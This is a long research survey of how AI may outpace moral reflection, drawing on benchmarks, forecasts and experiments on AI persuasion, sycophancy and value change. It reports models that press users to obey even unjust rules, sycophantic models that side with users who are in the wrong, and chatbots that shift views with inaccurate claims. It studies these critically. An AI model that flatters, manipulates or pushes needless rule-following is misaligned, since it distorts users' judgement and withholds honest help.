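Much moral progress may not depend on answering hard philosophical questions. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain already thought it was wrong to torment the innocent but had never seen inside a slave ship. In the late 1780s abolitionists printed a plan of one, the *Brookes*, showing hundreds of captives lying side by side. Readers who turned against the trade after seeing it had learned how captives were transported and applied a principle they already held.

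AI could speed up this kind of progress considerably. An inspector might ask it to read the records of every care home in the country and find those where residents lost weight after the owners cut evening staff. People could check the results by visiting those homes, and almost everyone already agrees that residents should get enough to eat.

This is a strong objection to Dai on old questions. It is weaker on the questions that AI raises, because no amount of records would let a parliament determine whether a software copy can own a house. People also have to be willing to act on the facts, and many slave traders knew what conditions on the ships were like and kept trading.

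AI that helps people apply their principles may also defer too much to existing rules. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes his research group's work on an unwanted effect of training models to follow rules. The models also push their users far too hard to follow rules, including absurd and unjust ones. If someone in 1850 had asked such a model how to hide a runaway slave, it might have told them to obey the law.

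### Technical progress by late 2026

AI has recently improved quickly at mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the newly released hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by a model the company had not released. Many came with proofs that the program Lean could check, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

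The research group METR estimates the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two and a half years later. METR found that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but it later lowered recent figures by up to 20%, and other estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

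AI has also taken over part of AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These ratings need independent confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

But Anthropic also found in September that AI had not doubled the speed of its research for a sustained period. The two findings are compatible, because even if the 26% that Claude led had taken no time at all, and everything else had gone at its old pace, the research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. People would still have been doing most of the work, and the research could not have finished before they did.

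The slowest part of research may be judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that AI is better at running experiments than at deciding what they establish. If so, the gap between checkable and uncheckable work also exists within technical research and slows technology too.

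Much of the extra work also never reaches the public. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. And firms have been fairly slow to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question.

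That is six percentage points a year, which is slow compared with AI's progress in mathematics but faster than American support for same-sex marriage grew, at about 1.6 points a year. The two rates measure different things, since a firm that uses AI to write invoices hasn't necessarily changed how anyone lives. Still, even if adoption seems slow to the AI industry, it may be too fast for moral opinion to keep up.

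### What tests of AI philosophy measure

AI has become much better at judging philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 objections to positions in ethics, politics, philosophy of mind and other subjects, and scored each for quality. They then asked models which of two objections to the same position was better, and counted a mistake more heavily when the main human rater had seen a bigger difference in quality. Random guessing gave an error of 0.173. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 scored 0.152, about an eighth lower than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 0.080 in August 2025, less than half the error of guessing.

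This counts against the simplest version of Dai's premise, in which AI improves only where answers are checkable. But the same experiment also supports his reason for expecting a gap. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and this kind of reasoning has helped them make rapid progress in mathematics and coding. It made little difference here:

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
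|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

The uncertainty is about 0.02 either way, so none of these differences is clear. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

One of their examples is an argument that claims to derive what someone ought to do from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise contains an "ought". Three experts thought this objection nearly worthless, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1. The experts preferred the objection that the second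 premise contains the hidden "ought", because that premise implies that her moral beliefs are true.

A model could also have gotten many answers right in this test just by recognizing the writing style. The long objections that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always good, and those written by AI were often weak.

*MoReBench* (2025), a second test, measures how well models reason about moral dilemmas. For this test, 53 experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. The models met about four-fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for weighing considerations against each other logically. Their scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or to how much users liked them (the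 correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match).

If moral reasoning doesn't improve along with technical skill, Dai's gap should widen as AI advances. But the study compared only 14 models, so a fairly strong relation between the two could easily fail to show up. The test also favoured long reasoning. In several model families the smallest model scored best, apparently because it wrote out more of the steps the experts had listed. After correcting for length, the largest model scored best in most families.

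The test is designed to accept different conclusions. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to the same dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. This is fair to people who disagree, but a high score therefore doesn't indicate moral progress. For example, experts in 1780 might have written criteria that rewarded carefully balancing the slave's suffering against the planter's property.

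AI can also write philosophy that experts rate highly. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), a three-year study, reviewers who were not told who wrote each text eventually rated AI's work above the average of philosophers with doctorates and professors on several measures. Yet over the same years philosophers became more critical of AI, and they agreed that it lacked original insight. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models' answers above most undergraduates' but below doctoral students'. Philosophers may underrate AI when they know they are reading it, or the reviewers' criteria may reward clear, well-organized writing, which AI produces easily, more than new ideas.

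Other tests are further from moral progress. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested whether models can understand existing views about the nature of law and apply them to American court opinions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had models imitate groups of physicists and philosophers answering questions about whether science describes reality, and compared the answers with a survey of real physicists and philosophers. The models' answers were more coherent than the people's. A model could do perfectly on this test by reproducing what people already think.

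Lazar believes that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, which seems plausible. He distinguishes between recognizing a reason and acting on it, and his group has mostly studied recognition. In a society, people also have to adopt the reasoning themselves. An AI may recognize immediately that a law is unjust, while voters take thirty years to agree.

AI may also become harder to test as it improves. Speakers in a Forethought interview asked whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since people find it hard to judge work above their own level. They also considered the danger that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird and settle for mediocre ones. For example, a grader in 1700 might have failed an AI for proposing that women should vote.

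### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, unless people agree to slow it down.

To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also imagine technology advancing at its actual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is the case in the earlier backlog calculation where technology advances ten times as fast as before and reflection doesn't speed up.

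The forecast rests on a model of how research effort turns into progress. A common equation of this kind is

*g* = *c* × *L*ᵃ / *T*ᵇ

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *L* is the total research effort, *T* is the current level of technology, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* is less than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* is positive because people make the easy discoveries first. If *a* were one half, for example, making technology grow 10 times as fast would take 100 times the research effort, and still more as the easy discoveries ran out.

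Using their own estimates of these effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. The number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year, so AI would have to supply nearly all of the increase. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do is growing 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability becomes ten times cheaper and the available computing power grows two and a half times. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year after it equals all human research effort. After a decade it would be about ten million times larger, enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress.

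The first big assumption is that AI will equal human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades and perhaps within one. Many forecasters expect something similar to take longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if such AI arrives this century. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Toby Ord, the philosopher behind the long reflection, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

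The forecast also assumes that more thinking will produce more technology. Drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment, however many AI researchers there are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by raising the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. It also argues that AI could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations. But more thinking speeds up research only where a lack of thinking is holding it back. The finding that a large rise in coding produced a much smaller rise in releases suggests that other obstacles can quickly become the limit.

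MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields. Medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology supplied the whole century's worth. This makes their forecast more plausible but less alarming for human values, because a hundred years of progress in pure mathematics would barely change how most people live. A few years of progress in addictive games and in drugs that alter what people want could be far more disruptive.

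MacAskill and Moorhouse also define technological progress very broadly, to include intellectual advances of all kinds. Their list of what happened in the last century includes animal rights, feminism and new theories of justice. So part of the century of progress they forecast could be in moral philosophy itself, though philosophy lacks the easy checks that have helped AI advance in mathematics. They expect the main shortfall to be in people, because human brains and institutions won't run ten times as fast even if AI gives them excellent advice.

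### What would show the gap widening

Researchers have measured rapid gains in AI's technical skill and philosophical judgement, but a tenfold acceleration of technology is still a forecast. Between versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length of software task that a model could complete grew about sixtyfold, while the error in judging philosophical objections roughly halved. Nobody has measured AI's effects on technology and moral thinking on the same scale, so we can't calculate the gap between them.

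To compare AI's progress in philosophy and software, researchers could measure how long an expert needs to write a piece of philosophy that blind judges rate as highly as a model's, and track this time across models, as METR does for software. If the time grew much faster for software than for philosophy, AI's abilities would be moving in the direction Dai predicted. The judges would have to reward original thought and not just polish. A competition for essays written mainly by AI, judged by David Chalmers and other well-known philosophers, is due to announce its results at the end of January 2027. Holding it every year under the same rules would give some idea of how fast AI is improving at philosophy.

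Better philosophy from AI wouldn't show that people's moral thinking had kept up with technology. To test that, researchers could measure how long a society takes to settle a moral question after a technology raises it, and how much technology changes in the meantime. In Ogburn's example of factory injuries, the delay was about 40 years. Suppose AI cut such delays to 20 years but made technology advance five times as fast. People would settle each question sooner, but during those 20 years technology would change as much as it used to in 100. They would have to settle the question within eight years to see no more change than before.

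Researchers could start with small questions, such as how long schools take to agree on when a pupil's use of AI counts as cheating, and how many new uses appear before they agree.

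## What studies show about AI's effect on moral judgement and values

Psychologists have measured how talking to AI about right and wrong affects individuals, but nobody has tracked how a whole society's moral thinking changes as AI spreads. In some experiments, they instructed the AI to change people's minds. Wei Dai treats that kind of manipulation as a separate danger. The argument about obedient AI depends on side effects, the changes that occur when an AI is only meant to help.

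The argument is about values, which guide many of a person's choices for years. Most experiments measure something narrower, such as a belief about facts, an attitude to one policy, or a single choice.

### When someone tells AI to persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against skilled human persuaders in experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which showed how much ratings would change anyway. AI moved ratings by roughly 13 to 14 points more than these chats did. The human persuaders moved them too, but by less:

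| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 4.1 |

The AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from the quantity of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

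An AI that is only trying to help also writes long answers full of claims, and the woman who asked whether she had to keep paying for her disabled brother's care would have received one. This makes Dai's worry about persuasive but wrong arguments more plausible. However, the AI in these experiments was instructed to argue for one side, so the results don't show how much an honest analysis would have changed her mind.

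In another experiment in the series, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give it. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Most people would probably approve of that result, so we can't conclude that AI corrupts people just because it persuades them.

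The closest test for moral judgements is much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the first chatbot argued for leniency, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Ratings did not change after conversations with the second chatbot, though participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

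One weakness is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway because they are partly due to chance. Ratings in the other conversations started at an average of 5.4, already close to the middle, so they would show little of this movement. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled the problem out, but the result needs repeating with more people. The study also covers judgements of only a few particular acts, despite its title, and participants' views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently.

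### When AI only helps someone think

In the experiment most directly relevant to obedient AI, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, 2026) gave the AI no view to promote. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation.

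Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about the same dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

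The questionnaire measured how much importance people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The effect of the conversation is

(chat group after − chat group before) − (reading group after − reading group before)

Subtracting the reading group's change removes any effect of the dilemmas, of writing advice, or of filling in the questionnaire twice. The conversations moved people towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 6-point scale, depending on the model. This shift of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations is enough to take an average person past about 64% to 69% of the comparison group. All three models moved people in the same direction, mainly by raising the importance of success and power.

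Dai's argument depends on side effects like this one. The AI followed its instructions and nobody asked it to change anyone's values, but people's priorities still shifted. How much participants liked or trusted the AI didn't predict how far their priorities moved, so the shift would be hard for a user to notice.

By the third dilemma, though, the shift had almost disappeared. Even a half-hour shift can matter if the person does something irreversible during it, as H does when he sends the letters that remove his sister from the family firm. But Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action people recommended, so the shift may not have changed their advice.

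The comparison is also limited because the fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a live model could introduce new ones. New considerations might influence people in the same way if they came from a book. No group discussed the dilemma with a friend, so the experiment can't show whether AI shifts values more than ordinary conversation does.

### When AI agrees with the user

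In this research, sycophancy means affirming users' views and actions whether or not they deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models posts from a web forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided that each writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

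They then had 800 Americans discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The endorsing AI was about as agreeable as leading commercial products. On 7-point scales, people who talked to it felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants in these experiments wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

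These experiments had no neutral AI, so we can't tell whether the AI's endorsement or its disapproval moved people. In the discussions of real quarrels, people rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 after endorsement and 4.2 after disapproval. If people who had talked to nobody would have given themselves 5.0 (an invented figure), then endorsement added only 0.2 points and disapproval took away 0.8.

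A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared the effects of flattering and neutral AI on 1,099 people who talked to it about conflicts. Flattery didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This gives some support to the idea that part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the AI that disapproved. But blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results could hold.

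If so, a critical AI can lead people to admit fault, which would be encouraging. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They said it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice, and an obedient AI would give them the flattery they preferred.

Flattery doesn't obviously change people's values. A man who thinks he was right to shout at his sister becomes more confident of it when flattered and loses a reason to reconsider, but his values stay the same. These experiments are therefore more relevant to whether AI slows the reflection that might improve people's values than to whether it changes those values.

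Friends can offset an AI's flattery if people still talk to them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people do in a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. They also rated their real-world social interactions slightly less satisfying (5.51 against 5.70). The researchers found no measurable drop in the time they spent with other people or in their willingness to admit that they might be wrong.

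### When people ask AI who is right

Outside the laboratory, some people choose to let AI make moral judgements for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, at the time.) Among other things, the researchers looked for users who relied on the AI to decide what was right or wrong, which could let the AI's values replace their own.

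Severe cases, in which someone systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would therefore have at least 10,000 severe cases a day. In moderate and severe cases, people typically asked whether they had been wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI gave a verdict, often on the character of someone only the user had described, and users rarely objected.

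People also act on what AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

People can ask for a moral verdict without losing their own values. They have always taken such questions to priests, parents and friends, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. They looked for signs that users had ended up with judgements that weren't their own and found none, but in about 2 of every 10,000 conversations they found users who regretted what they had done. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI, then felt that the words weren't their own.

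Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted values, but this is weak evidence that AI doesn't distort them. Their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognized it and complained in the same conversation, and a man who has sincerely adopted the AI's view of his wife has no reason to complain. They also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't check whether a user judged people differently six months later.

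They also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk to users' beliefs, values or actions received better ratings than average. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the reasons aren't clear, since the people who sent in ratings may also have changed. If developers train models to produce what users rate highly, they may unintentionally encourage people to hand over more of their judgement.

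### When AI mediates a disagreement

Evidence that AI can help people reflect comes mostly from group discussions. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a group write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The group then criticizes the best draft, and the AI revises it.

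*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants in a large British study preferred an AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference. The paper also reports that the AI's statements took account of minority views instead of just repeating the majority's. Tessler and colleagues also found that participants often moved towards a shared position.

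Suppose five siblings disagree about whether their mother should go into a care home. A mediator might find that all of them want her to be safe and that none is willing to be the only carer. Knowing this would let them stop arguing about who loves her most, but it wouldn't tell them whether moving her would be right.

Agreement is a poor measure of moral progress because a group can easily agree on a mistake. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" here means what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, which may not be what they deeply believe. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine only looks for agreement among people who are already informed and doesn't inform them itself. If all the participants are wrong about the facts, the statement they agree on will be wrong too.

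Mediation may not speed up reflection much either. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI can combine thousands of opinions faster than any human mediator, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A society that used them might reach agreements far more quickly, but its citizens wouldn't have done the thinking and might not understand or accept the result.

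### How long the effects last

The experiments differ greatly in how long their effects persisted:

| Study and measure | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: attitude to a policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after a median of 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: charitable gift | 21 pence out of £1 | None detected after about 4.5 months |
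| Teng and colleagues: moral rating pushed towards leniency | 0.5 points on a 9-point scale | 0.7 points after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues: personal over social values | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 6-point scale | Near zero by the next task |

Most of these results fit the survey evidence that adults' views tend to be settled. People's views shifted during a conversation and then largely shifted back. Teng's result is the exception and the least secure of the four.

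Values can stay changed for longer when someone deliberately tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to shift people's reported values and found small to medium effects. In one earlier study, a 30-minute session still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The effects in Rahman and colleagues' own experiment may therefore have faded quickly because the conversation was gentle, rather than because of a general limit on how much AI can change people.

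People who use AI every day may also have another conversation before the effect of the last one has worn off. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation about the same policy every month for a year. If each conversation only renews the first shift, their view will never be much more than 13 points from where it started. If each one adds a lasting 2 points, their view will have moved about 24 points by the end of the year and will keep moving. These figures are only illustrations, and an experiment with single conversations can't show which pattern is right.

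Trials of repeated use are still short, and they mostly measure mood and relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) looked for effects on people's social lives by having them either chat with Replika, an AI companion, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. In a month-long trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI that tried to form a relationship with its users put them in a slightly better mood (by about 2.5 percentage points) than AI that avoided one. The benefit shrank with repeated use, and users' wellbeing didn't improve.

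The month-long trial also found that people stayed attached to the AI while enjoying it less. This is a little like the boy with the game, who kept asking for something that was no longer doing him much good. But feeling attached to a chatbot after a month is a much smaller change than giving up one's friends, and the trial didn't measure whether people's values had changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression. The surveys can't show whether the conversations cause these problems, because unhappy people may talk to AI more. In their own trial, the effects of flattery weren't concentrated among people with few friends or a strong prior trust in AI. If that holds over years, ordinary users would be affected too, though perhaps only slightly.

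### How to test the effect of faster change

All these experiments vary what an AI does in conversation, not how fast technology arrives, which is what Dai's argument is mainly about. They also measure individuals, while a society's values depend on how people influence each other. A small shift in the same direction in everyone could gradually change what people in a town regard as normal, while larger shifts in different directions might cancel out.

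A direct test would introduce the same technology to two sets of towns at different speeds. Suppose a company has eight new AI products that nobody can buy elsewhere, such as a companion that remembers years of conversation, a simulation of a dead relative, and an agent that settles family disputes. The company releases all eight within three months in a randomly chosen half of the towns, and one every three months for two years in the other half.

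After two years, every town has the same products, but the fast towns have had most of them for longer. Researchers should therefore also compare the towns a year after each one's last product arrived, when the slow towns have had most of the products for longer. If the fast towns differ from the slow ones in the same way in both comparisons, the reason is probably the speed of change rather than longer use.

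Researchers would repeatedly give people the same values questionnaire and record decisions that are hard to undo, such as cutting off a relative or signing a long contract. People from fast and slow towns would meet for a weekend to discuss how they had changed and whether they were glad of it. Dai's argument implies that people in the fast towns would regret more decisions. If Robin Hanson is right that people can adapt to much faster change, the difference should be small or soon disappear. Researchers could also give half the towns of each kind an AI that helps people think before they decide, to test whether this makes up for the speed.

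The study would have to be large, because people in the same town resemble each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each set of towns needs roughly

*n* = (16 / *d*²) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

people, where *m* is the number questioned in each town and *r* is the share of the variation in values that lies between towns. For a difference of 0.1, with 50 people in each town and an *r* of 0.02 (an assumed figure), *n* is about 3,200. That means 64 towns of each kind, or 128 altogether.

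Few companies would agree to withhold their products from 64 towns for two years. A less expensive method would use accidental differences in timing, as economists did when they studied the contraceptive pill. AI companies often release a feature in one country months before another. Researchers could survey the same people in both countries before the first release and again over the next several years, to see at least whether values changed sooner in the country that got the feature first.

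## What separates corrupted values from changed ones

Regret is the simplest sign that a change in values went wrong, but a study that counted regrets could miss the worst cases, because someone who has come to love what ruined them doesn't regret it. Whether that person's values are corrupt or merely different depends on the standard we use, and people disagree about whether any standard could be correct.

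### Whether values can be mistaken

In the 2018 thread under his definition of alignment, Paul Christiano said he would normally describe the problem by saying that society's values will evolve and that we have preferences about how they do. Wei Dai objected that this description rests on an unstated assumption that there are no moral truths.

He asked Christiano to imagine someone saying the same of mathematicians, that their beliefs will evolve and they have preferences about how that happens. Many mathematicians would protest that they want their beliefs to be true. If they prefer some ways of changing their minds, it is only because those ways seem to them more likely to lead to the truth.

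An obedient AI's job depends on which reading is correct. Suppose an angler doesn't care about fish pain and never wants to. If people only have preferences about how their values evolve, his AI serves him well by steering him away from documentaries about fish. If there is a truth about whether fish pain matters, the AI may be helping him stay wrong. Dai thought that in that case an AI, and indirectly its designer, might be obliged to help people discover their true values, which could mean solving hard problems in philosophy.

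Dai also thought people could lose more if there are true values than if they have only preferences. If there are true values and people build the future around other ones, the result would be really bad. If people have only preferences, their values may still evolve in ways they didn't want, but the future will at least suit the values they end up with, "so not all is lost". He also asked whether Christiano meant that someone who doesn't care how his values change can't lose anything when they do. That would be strange, because the people who care least would be the safest.

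This matters even if moral truths are unlikely to exist. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they exist, and that drift would destroy 50% of the future's value if they do and 5% if they don't (all invented figures). The expected loss is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%, and 10 of those 14 percentage points come from the unlikely case where moral truths exist. However, the calculation works only if value can be measured on the same scale in both cases, and nobody knows how to establish that.

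The comparison with mathematics is weakest in explaining how people would learn moral truths. Unlike mathematicians who disagree about a proof, people with a moral disagreement about fish usually can't find out which of them is wrong. Carlsmith considers this the strongest objection to moral realism, but he points out that it is also hard to explain how anyone knows mathematical truths. He is less confident than many people on these forums that realism is false.

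Realists and subjectivists both still need a way to judge particular changes in values. A realist can use the tests below as evidence that a change brought someone closer to the truth, while for a subjectivist, passing the right test may be all that makes a change right.

### Asking people afterwards or beforehand

The easiest test is whether people are glad about the change afterwards. The main objection is that whatever corrupts people can also make them glad about it. Carlsmith says that anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as seeing the light.

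In a milder example he gives, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Before reading it he would call the book brainwashing, and afterwards he would say it had shown him a better way to live. Judging the change by what he would say afterwards favours the egoist simply because the egoist comes later.

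This conflict between earlier and later selves also occurs in ordinary life. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) describes someone who takes a job at a school with many jaded staff and may come to care more about being accepted by them than about teaching well. Standard decision theory recommends the option a person values most, but it doesn't settle whether to use present or future values. Randell discusses the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's solution, which weights the valuations of each past, present and possible future self and adds them up.

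Suppose the teacher now rates a career of struggling for her weakest pupils at 10 and a comfortable one at 4, and expects her later self to rate them at 3 and 8. If the later self has a weight of *w* and the present self has the rest, the totals are

struggle: 10(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 10 − 7*w*

comfort: 4(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 4 + 4*w*

She should struggle on if *w* is below 6/11, or about 55%, and get comfortable if it is above. The dispute is then about how to choose *w*. If each self's weight were proportional to the years it will live, someone who expected to live for centuries would have to give her present self almost no weight.

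Randell also argues that the risk of becoming someone else can be part of what makes an experience valuable. A teacher can be proud of having stayed committed to her pupils partly because she might have lost that commitment. An AI that protected people from every such risk would therefore deprive them of some of that value.

The beforehand test is whether people would have approved of the change in advance if they had known the facts and reflected carefully. It rules out the paperclip example and underlies most talk of idealized values. Carlsmith was drawn to the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealized version of them would value, but he found it hard to say which version.

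Full information would require a mind far larger than any human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to give up a world of happy puppies for intricate patterns of light. This being can't explain the appeal and thinks the patterns are probably not conscious. Carlsmith can't tell whether it is a wiser version of himself or an alien that used to be him.

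More modest kinds of reflection have a similar problem. People may reach different conclusions depending on which books they read first, so someone has to choose the procedure. If we use the one a person favours now, we assume that his present views about reflection can't be mistaken. We could instead use the one he would favour after reflecting, but we would first have to choose a procedure for that reflection.

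Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves make better advisers than judges, and that people must partly create their values by choosing. A commenter added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to a procedure they barely understand.

This weakens the beforehand test but doesn't make it useless, because advisers who disagree about most things may still all reject a few of the same ones. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to torture cats. Zvi Mowshowitz relied on a similar idea in his conversation with Robin Hanson. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz thought most people from the past would endorse our rejection of slavery if they reflected on it.

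### How the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann tries to judge changes in values without first deciding which values are better. In forum posts and in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she describes what she calls the value change problem. Human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI is increasingly able to affect people's values. Designers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

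She uses "legitimacy" to describe the process, as people do when they call an election legitimate without liking the winner. She suggests judging it by how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

She illustrates them with jazz. One man senses from a friend's enthusiasm that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he loves the music too. A woman comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up with the same taste, but only the man directed the process and could have stopped at any time.

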